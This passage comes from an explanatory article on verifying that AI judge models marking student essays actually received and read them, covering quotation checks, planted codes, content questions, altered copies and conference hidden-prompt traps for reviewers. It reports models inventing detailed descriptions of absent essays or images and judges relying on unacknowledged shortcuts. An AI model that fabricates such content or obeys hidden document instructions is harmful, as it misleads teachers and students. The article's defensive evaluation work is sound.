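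Cleaning can also skew the set of questions that remain. It leaves only those that all three models got wrong without the image, so the answer that seems most likely from the text is always wrong. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned results are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

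The equivalent for essays would be to remove every essay whose teacher's mark is close to the judge's blank-run score. Mostly very good and very bad essays would remain, and on these a judge that reads should clearly outperform one that guesses. The test would be demanding, because Kay and colleagues found the largest errors on such essays, but the remaining essays wouldn't represent the whole class.

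### Comparing each answer with a blank

A blank run can also be part of everyday use. *MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that interprets heart recordings and scans. It combines three specialist models with a program that coordinates them and checks their answers.

According to the developers' project page, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the system rephrases each question three times and sends each version to the specialist model to see whether the answers agree. It also sends the question without the image, and flags the reply as a possible mirage if the model answers with similar confidence. It then calculates a confidence score from how well the answers to the rephrased questions agree and how much the answer changes without the image. A low score leads to a refusal or a warning.

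AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the whole system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. Asadi and colleagues credit the system's checks rather than its specialist models, which do produce mirages when used alone. These are the developers' own results and cover one medical field.

The method would require fewer blank runs for essays. MARCUS requires a new blank run for each question, but a department that sends the same template 1,000 times can compare every essay with the same set of blank-run scores.

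It would also work less well, because a score contains much less information than a description of a heart scan. Suppose the department flags every score within half a point of the blank-run mean, from 6.5 to 7.5. In the made-up example from before, 20 of the 1,000 essays are missing. The rule would flag about 14 of them, along with about 243 of the 980 essays that arrived. Someone would have to check all 257 saved prompts to find those 14, while a program that checked the length of every prompt would find all 20.

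## Does a comment on each criterion show that the text was read?

A score of 28 doesn't describe what is in essay 417, so a teacher can't catch a mistake in the score. One remedy is to have the judge model write a criterion comment before it scores each criterion. This is a remark about the particular document that could turn out to be false. The comments only work as a check if a person or a program then compares them with the document.

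For the economics essays, each criterion would need two fields:

```
"argument_comment":  one remark about this essay, or "not_received"
"argument":          0 to 10, or "not_received"
```

The comment comes before the score because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the score came first, the model would write the comment to fit it.

### Praise for headings that weren't there

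In 2024 the Daily Dot reported on a TikTok video by a student called Rai, who had received an A for a paper. Her professor's feedback praised her headings and subheadings for making the paper easy to follow, but she hadn't used any. The A alone would have given her no reason for suspicion, but she could check the remark about headings and knew it was false.

Rai concluded that her professor had used ChatGPT, and an online detector rated the feedback 99% AI-generated. Several commenters distrusted such detectors, and one thought the headings were better evidence. The story comes from her video, and nobody has confirmed it.

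Even if the account is accurate, the false remark doesn't show that a model marked a paper it never received, though it was a good reason to investigate. The model might have had the paper and misread it, or the professor might have pasted in stock feedback. One commenter described a calculus professor who gave every student the same exam feedback, and another described a university platform with ready-made comments to match the rubric.

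Rai was also in a good position to notice because she had written the paper. A teacher who uses a judge model to avoid reading 1,000 essays would have to open each one to check the model's remarks. A random sample of 20 would have only a 2% chance of including essay 417.

A second model could do the comparison, but it needs the essay too. As with the word counts, its copy should come from the students' original files, not from the program that may have lost the text.

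### Descriptions of things nobody sent

A model that invents an essay can also invent remarks about it, such as the praise for essay 417's treatment of poorer drivers. Asking for four comments instead of one could therefore produce four invented comments.

The best evidence for this objection comes from research on images. Asadi and colleagues compared the explanations that models wrote with and without the image, and saw no noticeable difference in the visual descriptions. Without an image, the models often described one that would have justified their answer, and didn't mention the clues in the question that might have led them to it.

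The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions also produced convincing explanations. It had only 3 billion parameters, but its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations and to those of much larger models that accept images, and some were indistinguishable from them.

These are the researchers' own assessments. The paper doesn't describe a blind test of whether radiologists could tell the two kinds of explanation apart, so we don't know how often they would succeed. The small model had also trained on questions from the same collection, which would have helped it learn what a typical answer looks like.

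The examples show that an invented description can be very detailed, so detail alone is no reason for a teacher to trust a remark. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that nobody had supplied, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable microscopic features. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, from a photograph that didn't exist.

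But these explanations were convincing only to a reader without the slide. Anyone who had it could have seen that at least one of the two models was wrong. The finding is a strong argument against judging a comment by how plausible it sounds, but a much weaker one against comparing it with the document.

Comparing two comments on the same essay can also reveal that the model made up its content, as the teacher on OpenAI's forum found when ChatGPT produced two conflicting texts. Agreement between the comments is less informative, because two invented essays on this question might well both support charging and mention London.

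Invented comments can harm later drafts as well as the mark. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI systems revised their output using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the output had to be consistent with. On two of three sets of tasks, the revised output was worse than the original, and on the third the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one didn't make up for the missing source. A student who revised an essay to suit invented comments could also make it worse.

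### Three remarks on one essay

Suppose that essay 420 argues for a peak-hour charge. It discusses poorer drivers, and it proposes an exemption on Saturday mornings because the student's uncle sells flowers at a market then. The judge model returns three remarks, all of them true:

- "The thesis is clear, but the essay needs more evidence."
- "The essay considers how the charge would affect poorer drivers."
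- "The Saturday exemption rests on a single flower stall."

The remark about the thesis would suit almost any first-year essay, and the one about poorer drivers is easy to predict from the essay question. But a judge that hadn't received the essay would have almost no chance of guessing the flower stall.

To turn this into a rule, let a be the chance that a remark is true if the judge received the essay, and b the chance that it is true if the judge did not. A true remark then multiplies the odds that the essay arrived by

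likelihood ratio = a / b

A judge without the essay is in effect describing a different essay on the same question, so b is roughly the share of other essays on that question for which the remark would also be true. Since a can't be more than 1, the ratio can't be more than 1/b. A remark is therefore evidence of reading only to the extent that it would be false of other documents on the same subject.

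The table uses made-up values of b and assumes that 95% of remarks are true when the essay arrives. The teacher starts out thinking the essay is equally likely to have arrived or gone missing.

| Remark | b | Ratio if true | Chance the essay arrived, if the remark is true | Chance the essay arrived, if the remark is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear thesis, needs evidence | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
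| Considers poorer drivers | 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Exemption rests on a flower stall | 1% | 95 | 99% | 5% |

Even together, vague remarks are weak evidence that the model read the text. Four remarks like the one about the thesis, one for each criterion, would raise the probability only from 50% to 55%, even if they were independent. One remark about the flower stall raises it far more.

The last column shows why false remarks are worth following up, but its figures depend heavily on how often the judge misreads essays it has received. If the judge got details wrong 30% of the time, a false remark about a flower stall would leave a 23% chance that the judge had received the essay.

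A department can estimate b by checking a remark against other students' essays. If the remark is false of all 20 essays checked, b is probably below 14% and the ratio at least about 7. Comments from the blank run also help, because a judge's remarks aren't random when it has no essay. If half of those comments mention poorer drivers, the same remark about a real essay deserves little weight.

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) applied a similar idea to a batch of papers. It measured how much a model's feedback on each paper overlapped with human reviewers' comments, then measured the overlap again after pairing the feedback with human comments on a different paper, from the same journal and broad field or the same conference year. If the model mostly wrote generic feedback, the overlap should barely fall.

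A specific remark also shows only that the judge received the part of the text it describes. Essay 418 lost its second half, and the judge could have written four true and specific remarks about the first half. Asking for one remark about the conclusion would make the missing half easier to detect. Specific remarks can also reveal the mix-up with essay 419, which the token count missed, because remarks about another student's essay would mostly be false when checked against the correct essay.

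### Comments that resemble one another

The method works best if judge models write remarks like the one about the flower stall. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they will do so without being asked. The researchers collected 3,021 comments by 61 experienced American teachers on 448 student essays, and asked six models to comment on essays from the same assignments.

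On the same assignment, the models' comments were more alike than the teachers'. A measure of shared wording was 45% to 98% higher for the models, and a measure of similar meaning was 27% to 50% higher. When Tan and colleagues masked the quotations and the suggested rewordings, the gap in similarity of meaning widened to 48% to 59%. Much of the variety in the models' comments had apparently come from the students' own words.

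All these models had the essays, and the researchers removed inaccurate and irrelevant comments before comparing the rest. So even a true, relevant comment based on the text can give a teacher little evidence that the model read it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a similar weakness in GPT-4o's assessment of written answers to a Polish legal examination. GPT-4o overlooked many legal and logical faults that the examining committee found, and its feedback dealt more with surface features.

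A vague comment is therefore poor evidence of whether the model read the text. The prompt can include a more specific request, such as "name one claim, example or step in the argument that another essay on this question would be unlikely to contain". A model can still invent a detail, such as a flower stall, but someone can check whether it is in the essay.

Checking the comments still takes work, but a capable model can apparently do much of it. Tan and colleagues used three small models to decide whether comments were acceptable, and the models often disagreed, sometimes about legitimate praise. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, settled 37,056 of these disagreements. The researchers reviewed 5,000 cases in which Claude Sonnet 5 had overruled the majority, and agreed with its decision in 96% of them. They tested whether comments were accurate and relevant, but not whether they were specific.

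### Famous texts

The rule needs a correction for texts that a model remembers from training. Suppose the judge is asked to assess George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language" and remarks that Orwell attacks "dying metaphors". The remark is true of this essay and false of most others on the subject, but a model could easily write it from memory with only the title in its context.

In such a case, estimating b by comparing the remark with other documents gives a value that is much too low. If the model could recall the point 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, rather than 95. The comparison should instead test whether this model could have made the remark without this copy of the document.

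Published research papers raise the same problem, particularly if their abstracts are widely available. A judge with a search tool could also find a paper that the program had failed to send. First-year essays are safer because few are online, though a model may have been trained on the public essay collections that researchers use.

A simple control is to send the model only the title and author, ask for the usual comments, and later ignore any remark it could make from those alone. If the submitted version differs from the published one, a remark about the difference is better evidence that the model read the text.

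### Fixing the evidence before the score

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a stricter form of criterion comments, called Proof-Before-Preference, for a judge that compares two summaries of a document on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The judge first writes a note on each summary for every criterion and cites the passages that support it, without giving a verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The summaries are ranked by total score, and the judge's final explanation has to refer to the notes.

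Requiring a comment on each criterion is meant to stop a judge from choosing a winner for a bad reason and then inventing a better one. Tapwal and colleagues tested this by labelling summaries as the work of a language model or of older software. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so the labels should have made no difference.

After each judge had decided with the labels swapped, the researchers restored the original labels. Judges that gave a plain verdict with a short explanation changed their decision in 76% to 85% of cases. Judges that first considered the four criteria without locked notes did so in 76% to 82%. With Proof-Before-Preference, judges changed their decision in only 5% to 22% of cases.

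Ties could explain some of this improvement but are unlikely to explain all of it. With no labels, the Proof-Before-Preference judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, which left them fewer preferences to change. But the judges that considered criteria without locked notes also declared a tie in 71% to 84% of cases, and they still changed most of their decisions once the labels changed.

Criteria alone made judges more likely to reward padding. When Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to a summary, the share of verdicts in its favour rose by 4 to 11 percentage points for plain judges, 9 to 14 for judges with criteria, and at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. The criteria may have given judges more ways to justify rewarding length.

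The tests used five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. More importantly, the models always received the summaries and source document. The result is good evidence that fixed notes make a judge less sensitive to misleading labels, but it doesn't show that they reveal when the text is missing.

For essay 417, the judge could invent four notes, lock them and derive four scores from them without breaking the rules. The method becomes a reading check only if someone compares the notes with the essay before scoring. A program could make this comparison if every note contained an exact quotation.

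Even a true and specific remark might have little to do with the score. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani found in *The Silent Judge* that judge models relied on shortcuts introduced in the prompt without acknowledging them in their explanations. A judge could mention the flower stall but base its score on the essay's length. A swapped run would test for this better than another comment would.

### One rubric or several requests

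A department that wants a remark on each criterion might send a separate request for each. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, give a reason not to. Working at RAND, an American research organisation, they compared five ways of grading with a rubric:

- a single request with the whole rubric
- a rubric that a model had rewritten in more detail
- a separate yes-or-no request for every item on a list
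- a rubric that a model had split into weighted criteria and subcriteria
- a prompt that software had adjusted automatically, using artificial examples

The table shows the average difference from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better. The 235 essays are persuasive writing by American school students, and the biology test has 48 answers.

| Judge model | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, split rubric | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, item by item |
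|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 14.8% |

On the essays, splitting the rubric increased the error for all five models, though only slightly for GPT-4.1. In biology, splitting it seemed to help the smaller models, but with 48 answers most of those differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues recommend sending the whole rubric in one request by default.

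The study tested older models and measured only the accuracy of scores, so it can't show whether comments reveal a missing essay, or whether adding comments to a single request would make the scores worse. It does suggest that a department should ask for all four comments in one request. Separate requests for 1,000 essays would also mean sending 4,000 texts, any of which could be lost.

### When the comments match the marks

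*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) had six GPT and Llama models score 5,269 student essays and explain the scores. A program identified praise and criticism of features such as content and organisation in the explanations. The models generally gave more praise to essays they scored high and more criticism to essays they scored low. The pattern was weaker for some features, including word choice.

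The models agreed poorly with human markers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement between two human markers was 0.72 on the larger of the two essay collections. No model's agreement with either marker was above 0.30. Mathew and colleagues still see the match between comments and scores as a sign that the models grade coherently, which could make the models' feedback useful to teachers.

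That may be right, but a comment that agrees with its score is not evidence that the model read the essay. The model writes both in the same reply, so it can fit one to the other with or without an essay. The invented comment on essay 417 contains two compliments and one complaint, which fits the score of 28 out of 40. If comments match scores 95% of the time both with and without an essay, the likelihood ratio of a match is 1.

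The models also differed in what they praised. On one set of essays, about 60% of GPT-4.1's praise concerned ideas, while about half of Llama 2's concerned style. Both had read the same essays, so the difference came from the models.

The study also contains a real example of missing texts. One of its collections, DREsS, originally had 2,279 entries, but some had empty essay fields, and removing those left 1,917. If empty fields explain the whole reduction, 362 essays were missing, or 16% of the collection. Each model could have received hundreds of requests like number 417 if the researchers hadn't checked for empty fields, and comparing the comments with the scores wouldn't have revealed the problem.

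### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published test of how well criterion comments detect a missing document. The closest study is *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which examined current models that judge whether individual steps in an AI agent's work are mistakes. Because of a real software fault, the program that prepared the text for the judges left out every tool call (the part of a step in which an agent uses a tool), so 53 of the 60 steps were blank.

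The judges could answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot decide". When the text ended at the blank step, Claude Opus 5 chose "cannot decide" at least once in two attempts for each of the 53 steps. GPT-5.6 Luna called 42 of the 53 steps a mistake both times, including 22 of the 27 that were correct. Some of these answers may have been reactions to the blank itself, but the format did not let the judge explain.

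The fault was harder to notice when the text continued past the blank step. With the later text included, Claude Opus 5 called 14 steps mistakes after previously declining to judge them, although the tool calls were still missing. In essay marking, a model answer or another student's essay in the same request might have a similar effect.

Comments could have helped here by giving the judge somewhere to write that the step was blank. This is plausible because in *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 put a disclaimer in a field meant for a quotation. Xia and colleagues didn't collect written comments, so their study can't show how often a judge would report the blank step.

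A direct experiment would use several hundred unpublished essays on one question. Researchers would send the same marking request with the full essay, no essay, half the essay or another student's essay. They would also compare three reply formats: scores alone, ordinary comments before the scores, and comments that must contain a detail specific to the essay.

The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as noticing the fault. They could follow *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of outdated documents, which credits a judge with catching a fault only if the judge identifies the right document and gives the right reason. By that standard, "no essay text was supplied" would count as noticing the missing essay, but "the essay lacks evidence" wouldn't.

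For each reply that doesn't report a fault, readers who hadn't seen the request would receive the comments and 20 essays on the same question, including the one the judge was supposed to mark. They would pick the essay that best fits the comments. If the judge had invented the comments without an essay, readers should pick the right one about 5% of the time. If they did little better with comments on full essays, the method would have failed.

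The experiment would need many blank requests, because a good judge model usually reports that the essay is missing. Collecting 200 sets of invented comments would take about 1,100 requests if the model invents comments 18% of the time, and about 3,300 if it does so 6% of the time.

Whether the method is practical would depend on the result for full essays. If readers matched 90% of those comments to the right essay, a department with 1,000 essays would have to investigate about 100 that had arrived safely, compared with about 700 if readers matched only 30%.

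## What do quotations, planted markers and questions about the text prove?

Someone has to read an essay to check whether a comment about it is true, but a program can check an exact quotation by searching the essay for it. A program can also check whether the judge model has repeated a random code planted in the essay or correctly answered a short question about the text. A judge could pass all of these tests and still base its score on something other than the text. To find out whether the text affects the score, the department has to change an essay and mark it again.

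### Copying a passage for each criterion

For exact quotation, the judge copies a passage of 10 to 25 words for each criterion before it writes the comment and the score. At least one passage has to come from the beginning of the essay, one from the middle and one from the end. A program then takes these steps:

1. Take the essay's text from the student's original file.
2. Normalise the essay and the passages, so that differences in spacing, capitals or quotation marks don't count.
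3. Reject any passage that is too short or that also appears in the template.
4. Search the essay for each remaining passage and record its position.
5. Flag the essay if too many passages are missing, or if none comes from the last third.

The program has to search the original file, because the saved prompt may contain the fault it is meant to detect. Essay 418 lost the second half of its 1,800 words, so its prompt ends at word 900. A passage from word 850 looks like part of the conclusion in the prompt, but it comes before the halfway point in the original. The prompt for essay 419 contained another student's essay, so the judge would copy accurately from the wrong text. The program would find those passages in the saved prompt but not in the original file for essay 419.

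The template rule matters because students often repeat the question in their essays. A judge that received no essay could copy "charge drivers to enter its centre at peak hours" from the prompt, and the program would find those words in many real essays.

Normalising the quotation and the document before comparing them prevents many false alarms. PDF extraction may split "congestion" across two lines with a hyphen, or store the "fi" in "first" as a single character. Judges may also correct what they copy. If a student wrote "goverment" and the judge quotes "government", an exact search fails, so the program might allow a difference of one or two letters per passage. It shouldn't accept a paraphrase, which a judge could write without having received the text.

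Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how well models copy. They gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to support each claim with an exact quotation. The program that checked the quotations ignored differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and similar formatting, and accepted an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appeared in the right order. The table gives the results for six of the models.

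| Model | Quotations that match exactly | Quotations accepted under all the rules | Claims fully supported by accepted quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 94.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |

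The better models copy accurately enough for a reading check, but Claude Haiku 4.5 would cause a great many false alarms. Even with a good model, the rule should tolerate some failures. If 97.4% of quotations pass and failures are independent, at least one of four will fail for about 10% of essays, which would mean 98 false alarms among 980 essays that arrived. If the program flags an essay only when two or more quotations fail, the number falls to about 4. It should still flag an essay when only the passage from the end is missing, because a cut-off text would produce that result.

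All the models had the guidelines, and Zhang and colleagues chose questions that the guidelines answered. Their study therefore shows how often the search misses a real quotation, but not how often a model without the text would pass the search.

### What a matching passage establishes

A long quotation that matches the essay is strong evidence that the judge received that part of the text, unless it could have remembered the passage. As with comments on famous texts, giving the judge only the title and author shows what it can quote from memory.

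Some developers provide citation features that point to passages in a document. Anthropic's feature for Claude returns the cited text and its location. Software copies the text, so the model can't misquote it. But the citation refers to whatever document the software supplied, so the department still has to compare the returned text with the student's file.

Letting a model write the pointer itself is riskier. LongCite, which Zhang and colleagues mention, trains models to cite supporting sentences by their position in the text. A marking program that accepted only a sentence number would be easy to fool, because a model could cite sentence 14 without having received the essay, and almost every essay has at least 14 sentences.

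Quotations are weaker evidence about the judgement they accompany. Claude Opus 5 attached an accepted quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and partially supported most of the rest. When another model searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Claude had usually read enough to justify a claim but left some of the evidence out of its quotations.

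A judge can also quote the right evidence and ignore it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that gave one-sided verdicts on claims with evidence on both sides. When the judges had to list the evidence before ruling, they usually included the evidence against their verdict. Two open models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A judge could quote an essay's best argument and still give the essay the same score as every other.

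### A code that nobody could guess

A planted marker avoids the problem of remembered text. With 26 letters and 10 digits, the number of possible 8-character strings, such as K7Q2M9XB, is

36⁸ ≈ 2.8 trillion

A judge that returns the right string has almost certainly received the part of the document that contained it. With a different code at the beginning, middle and end of every essay, the reply also shows what went wrong:

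| Codes in the reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three | The text around each code arrived |
| Beginning only, or beginning and middle | The end is missing |
| Codes from another essay | The program sent the wrong file |
| None | The essay is missing, or the judge ignored the request |

Checking the codes won't reveal a missing passage that falls between two of them. If the codes are 500 words apart, a missing block of 100 words has only about a 20% chance of containing one. For PDFs that may lose whole pages, the department needs a code on every page.

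The codes have to go into the file before the upload. If the program adds them after extracting the text, a scanned essay could yield no text, and the judge would receive only the three codes. It would repeat all three, and the essay would appear to have arrived.

Even when every code comes back, the judge may have used nothing else in the essay.

### Hidden phrases at two conferences

Conference organisers have planted markers for the opposite purpose, to catch reviewers who gave a paper to a language model. ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, prohibited some of its reviewers from using language models. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling a model to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000.

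*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001.

The large number of candidate phrases made this possible. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) developed the method and also tested a marker with only 1,200 possible values, an opening phrase such as "This paper explores the key aspect". With about 53,000 reviews under the ban, up to 44 honest reviewers could have matched such a marker by chance. Another marker, an invented citation with 109,989 possible values, appeared in 98.6% of the model-written reviews in the paper's tests.

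A missing marker is much weaker evidence than a present one. Agarwal and colleagues found that most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the markers flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban. In the paper's anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model.

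The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts reviews and the other counts people who chose to answer a survey. Some of those people may also have used a model only to polish their own writing, a use the markers couldn't detect. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a missing code as proof that a document never arrived.

A department can ask the model for its codes openly, which should work better than a hidden instruction because developers train models to distrust hidden instructions. The department should first measure how often the model returns the code from an essay it has received. If the rate is 80%, the check would wrongly flag 196 of 980 essays.

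NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the reviewer Sören Auer saw the instruction after converting a PDF to Word. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had added it. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. When documents share a marker like this, it can't be used to detect a mix-up between them.

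Both problems are easy to avoid when marking essays. Each essay gets its own codes, and the prompt explains that they aren't part of the student's work. Otherwise a judge might lower the language score because of a code like K7Q2M9XB.

### Questions with answers on file

A content question asks for a fact from the essay, such as what the student's uncle sells in essay 420. A person or program with access to the original essay has to write the question and a short correct answer. The judge can't write its own questions, because if it has invented an essay, it can also invent questions that the invented essay answers. The teacher on OpenAI's forum had no recorded answer to compare with ChatGPT's first reply, so she could learn very little from the reply's fluency.

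Before using a question, the department should put it to the same model several times without the essay. Asadi and colleagues' models kept most of their accuracy on image questions when the images were missing, and questions about essays can be just as easy to guess. These made-up results show what might happen with essay 420:

| Question | Correct without the essay | Use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the essay discuss poorer drivers? | 9 of 10 | No |
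| On which day does the exemption apply? | 4 of 10 | No |
| What does the student's uncle sell? | 0 of 10 | Yes |

Saturday is an obvious guess for a traffic exemption, so a judge could answer the question about the day correctly without the essay. After ten failures on the question about the uncle, the true chance of guessing the answer could still be as high as 26%. If the judge answers correctly 95% of the time with the essay, a right answer multiplies the odds that the essay arrived by at least 0.95/0.26, or about 3.7. Right answers to two independent questions of this quality would multiply the odds by at least 13.

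A model may know the answer to a question about a published text from training. To avoid this problem, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) has a model choose a fact that determines the answer, change it in every passage that states or implies it, and remove clues to the original. If a famous paper had 240 participants and the altered copy has 310, a judge that answers 240 is probably relying on memory. The method also includes five checks for discarding faulty rewrites, such as those that leave the old value somewhere in the text.

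Content questions take a lot of work for a large batch, since someone has to write and test them for each essay. A program that has the original text could compare it with the saved prompt instead. The questions are most useful in a chat window, where a teacher has the document but can't see what the model received. Three good questions, one about each third of the essay, take a few minutes.

### Changing a fact and marking again

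An altered copy tests whether the judge uses the essay. For example, an essay might argue for a traffic charge by citing a survey in which traffic fell by 30%. In the altered copy, traffic rises by 30%, but the essay still concludes that the charge worked. The judge's comment on evidence should now mention the contradiction, and the score should fall.

Scores also change for no good reason. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, cite a study in which identical runs of one judge disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of pairs of verdicts. The department therefore needs a comparison copy with a harmless edit, such as American instead of British spelling. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) similarly combines changes that should alter a judge's score with changes in layout or wording that shouldn't. The effect to measure is

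effect = mean score with the altered fact − mean score with the harmless edit

If scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge marks each copy 10 times, the standard error of this difference is 0.5 × √(2/10), or about 0.22. A drop of one point would be clear evidence that the judge used the survey, but a drop of 0.3 could easily be chance.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested AI reviewers on altered copies of 133 papers on AI and language processing. They made 391 copies with a flaw in the reasoning, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support, and 540 copies with harmless edits. None of the reviewers responded significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits in score, tone or attention to soundness.

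To check that their method could detect a response to the flaw, they simulated a reviewer that always mentioned it and lowered the paper's score. Scores for flawed and harmless copies differed by 1.70 standard deviations for this simulated reviewer, but by only 0.13 for the best real one. The result is strong evidence against relying on those systems, which used GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and other models that are now old. But it doesn't show that the systems hadn't received the papers, because a reviewer can read a paper and still miss a bad inference.

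Newer models do better, but their results vary widely. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 357 errors into 30 papers that appeared after the models were trained. The errors ranged from typos to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that three models found with a one-sentence prompt and with detailed instructions.

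| Model | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

On machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors when given the detailed instructions. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered papers, so they weren't finding the errors just by flagging everything.

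Some other systems missed most of the planted errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two open models found 12.1% of the 145 errors inserted into 55 manuscripts. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper raised this to 22.2%. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found the planted error in 27% of 115 papers. Some of the errors counted as missed appeared in its working notes but not in its final review, so a review can omit errors that the model detected.

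These studies need difficult errors because they test skill at reviewing. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes putting 100 errors into 10 psychology papers. Current models caught the first set too easily, so the errors had to become subtler, and some involved deleting text. A department that wants to know whether its judge reads the text should instead use errors that no reader could miss.

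The score also has to move in the right direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed 493 pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a requirement and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed in the right direction for 37.7% of pairs, changed in the wrong direction for 17.8%, and stayed the same for 44.4%. Counting every change as a sign of reading would have raised the judge's success rate from about 38% to about 56%.

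Anichkov and colleagues found that their judge responded much more strongly when they changed the rule instead of the reply. The judge decides whether a reply violates a clause from a professional code of ethics. When they replaced the clause with one from another profession, 91.3% of the violations it had found disappeared. The department could test its rubric the same way, for example by replacing "Organisation" with a criterion that the essay plainly fails.

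Other material in the request can also interfere with how a judge uses the text. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges checked whether documents were still in force, using both the texts and a record of replacements. When the researchers removed entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated documents than when they had only the texts. If a marking request includes an abstract or another marker's notes, the department should change only the essay. A judge that relies on the notes will then miss the change.

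### What each check establishes, and what it costs

The table compares these methods with the ones from earlier sections. The costs are estimates for 1,000 essays.

| Check | Was the text delivered? | Can the judge reproduce it? | Did the score depend on it? | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt compared with the original | Yes, if the prompt is complete | No evidence | No evidence | A short program |
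| Criterion comments | Only the parts with specific, true remarks | Some details | No evidence | Somebody compares each comment with its essay |
| Exact quotations | The quoted passages | Yes, those passages | No evidence | About 107,000 output tokens and a short program |
| Planted markers | The places with codes | Only the codes | No evidence | A change to every file |
| Content questions | The passages with the answers | Yes, those facts | No evidence | Several tested questions per essay |
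| Altered copies | Only for the copies tested | No evidence | Yes, for the facts changed | 400 requests for 20 essays |
| Blank and swapped runs | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, on average | About 320 requests |

Of the checks applied to every reply, exact quotation gives the most evidence for the effort, because it requires no change to the students' files and a program can do all the comparing. Altered copies test something more important, but they show only how the judge usually behaves, not whether a particular essay, such as essay 417, arrived.

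### Twenty missing essays

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 essays are missing and the judge has invented marks for all of them. Suppose also that a comment check catches 70% of missing essays and wrongly flags 5% of those that arrived, while a quotation check catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for marking. The table also shows two ways to combine the checks, assuming their errors are independent.

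| The program flags an essay if | Missing essays caught | Essays wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comments fail | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| The quotations fail | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Either fails | 19.7 | 58.3 | 25% |
| Both fail | 13.3 | 0.5 | 96% |

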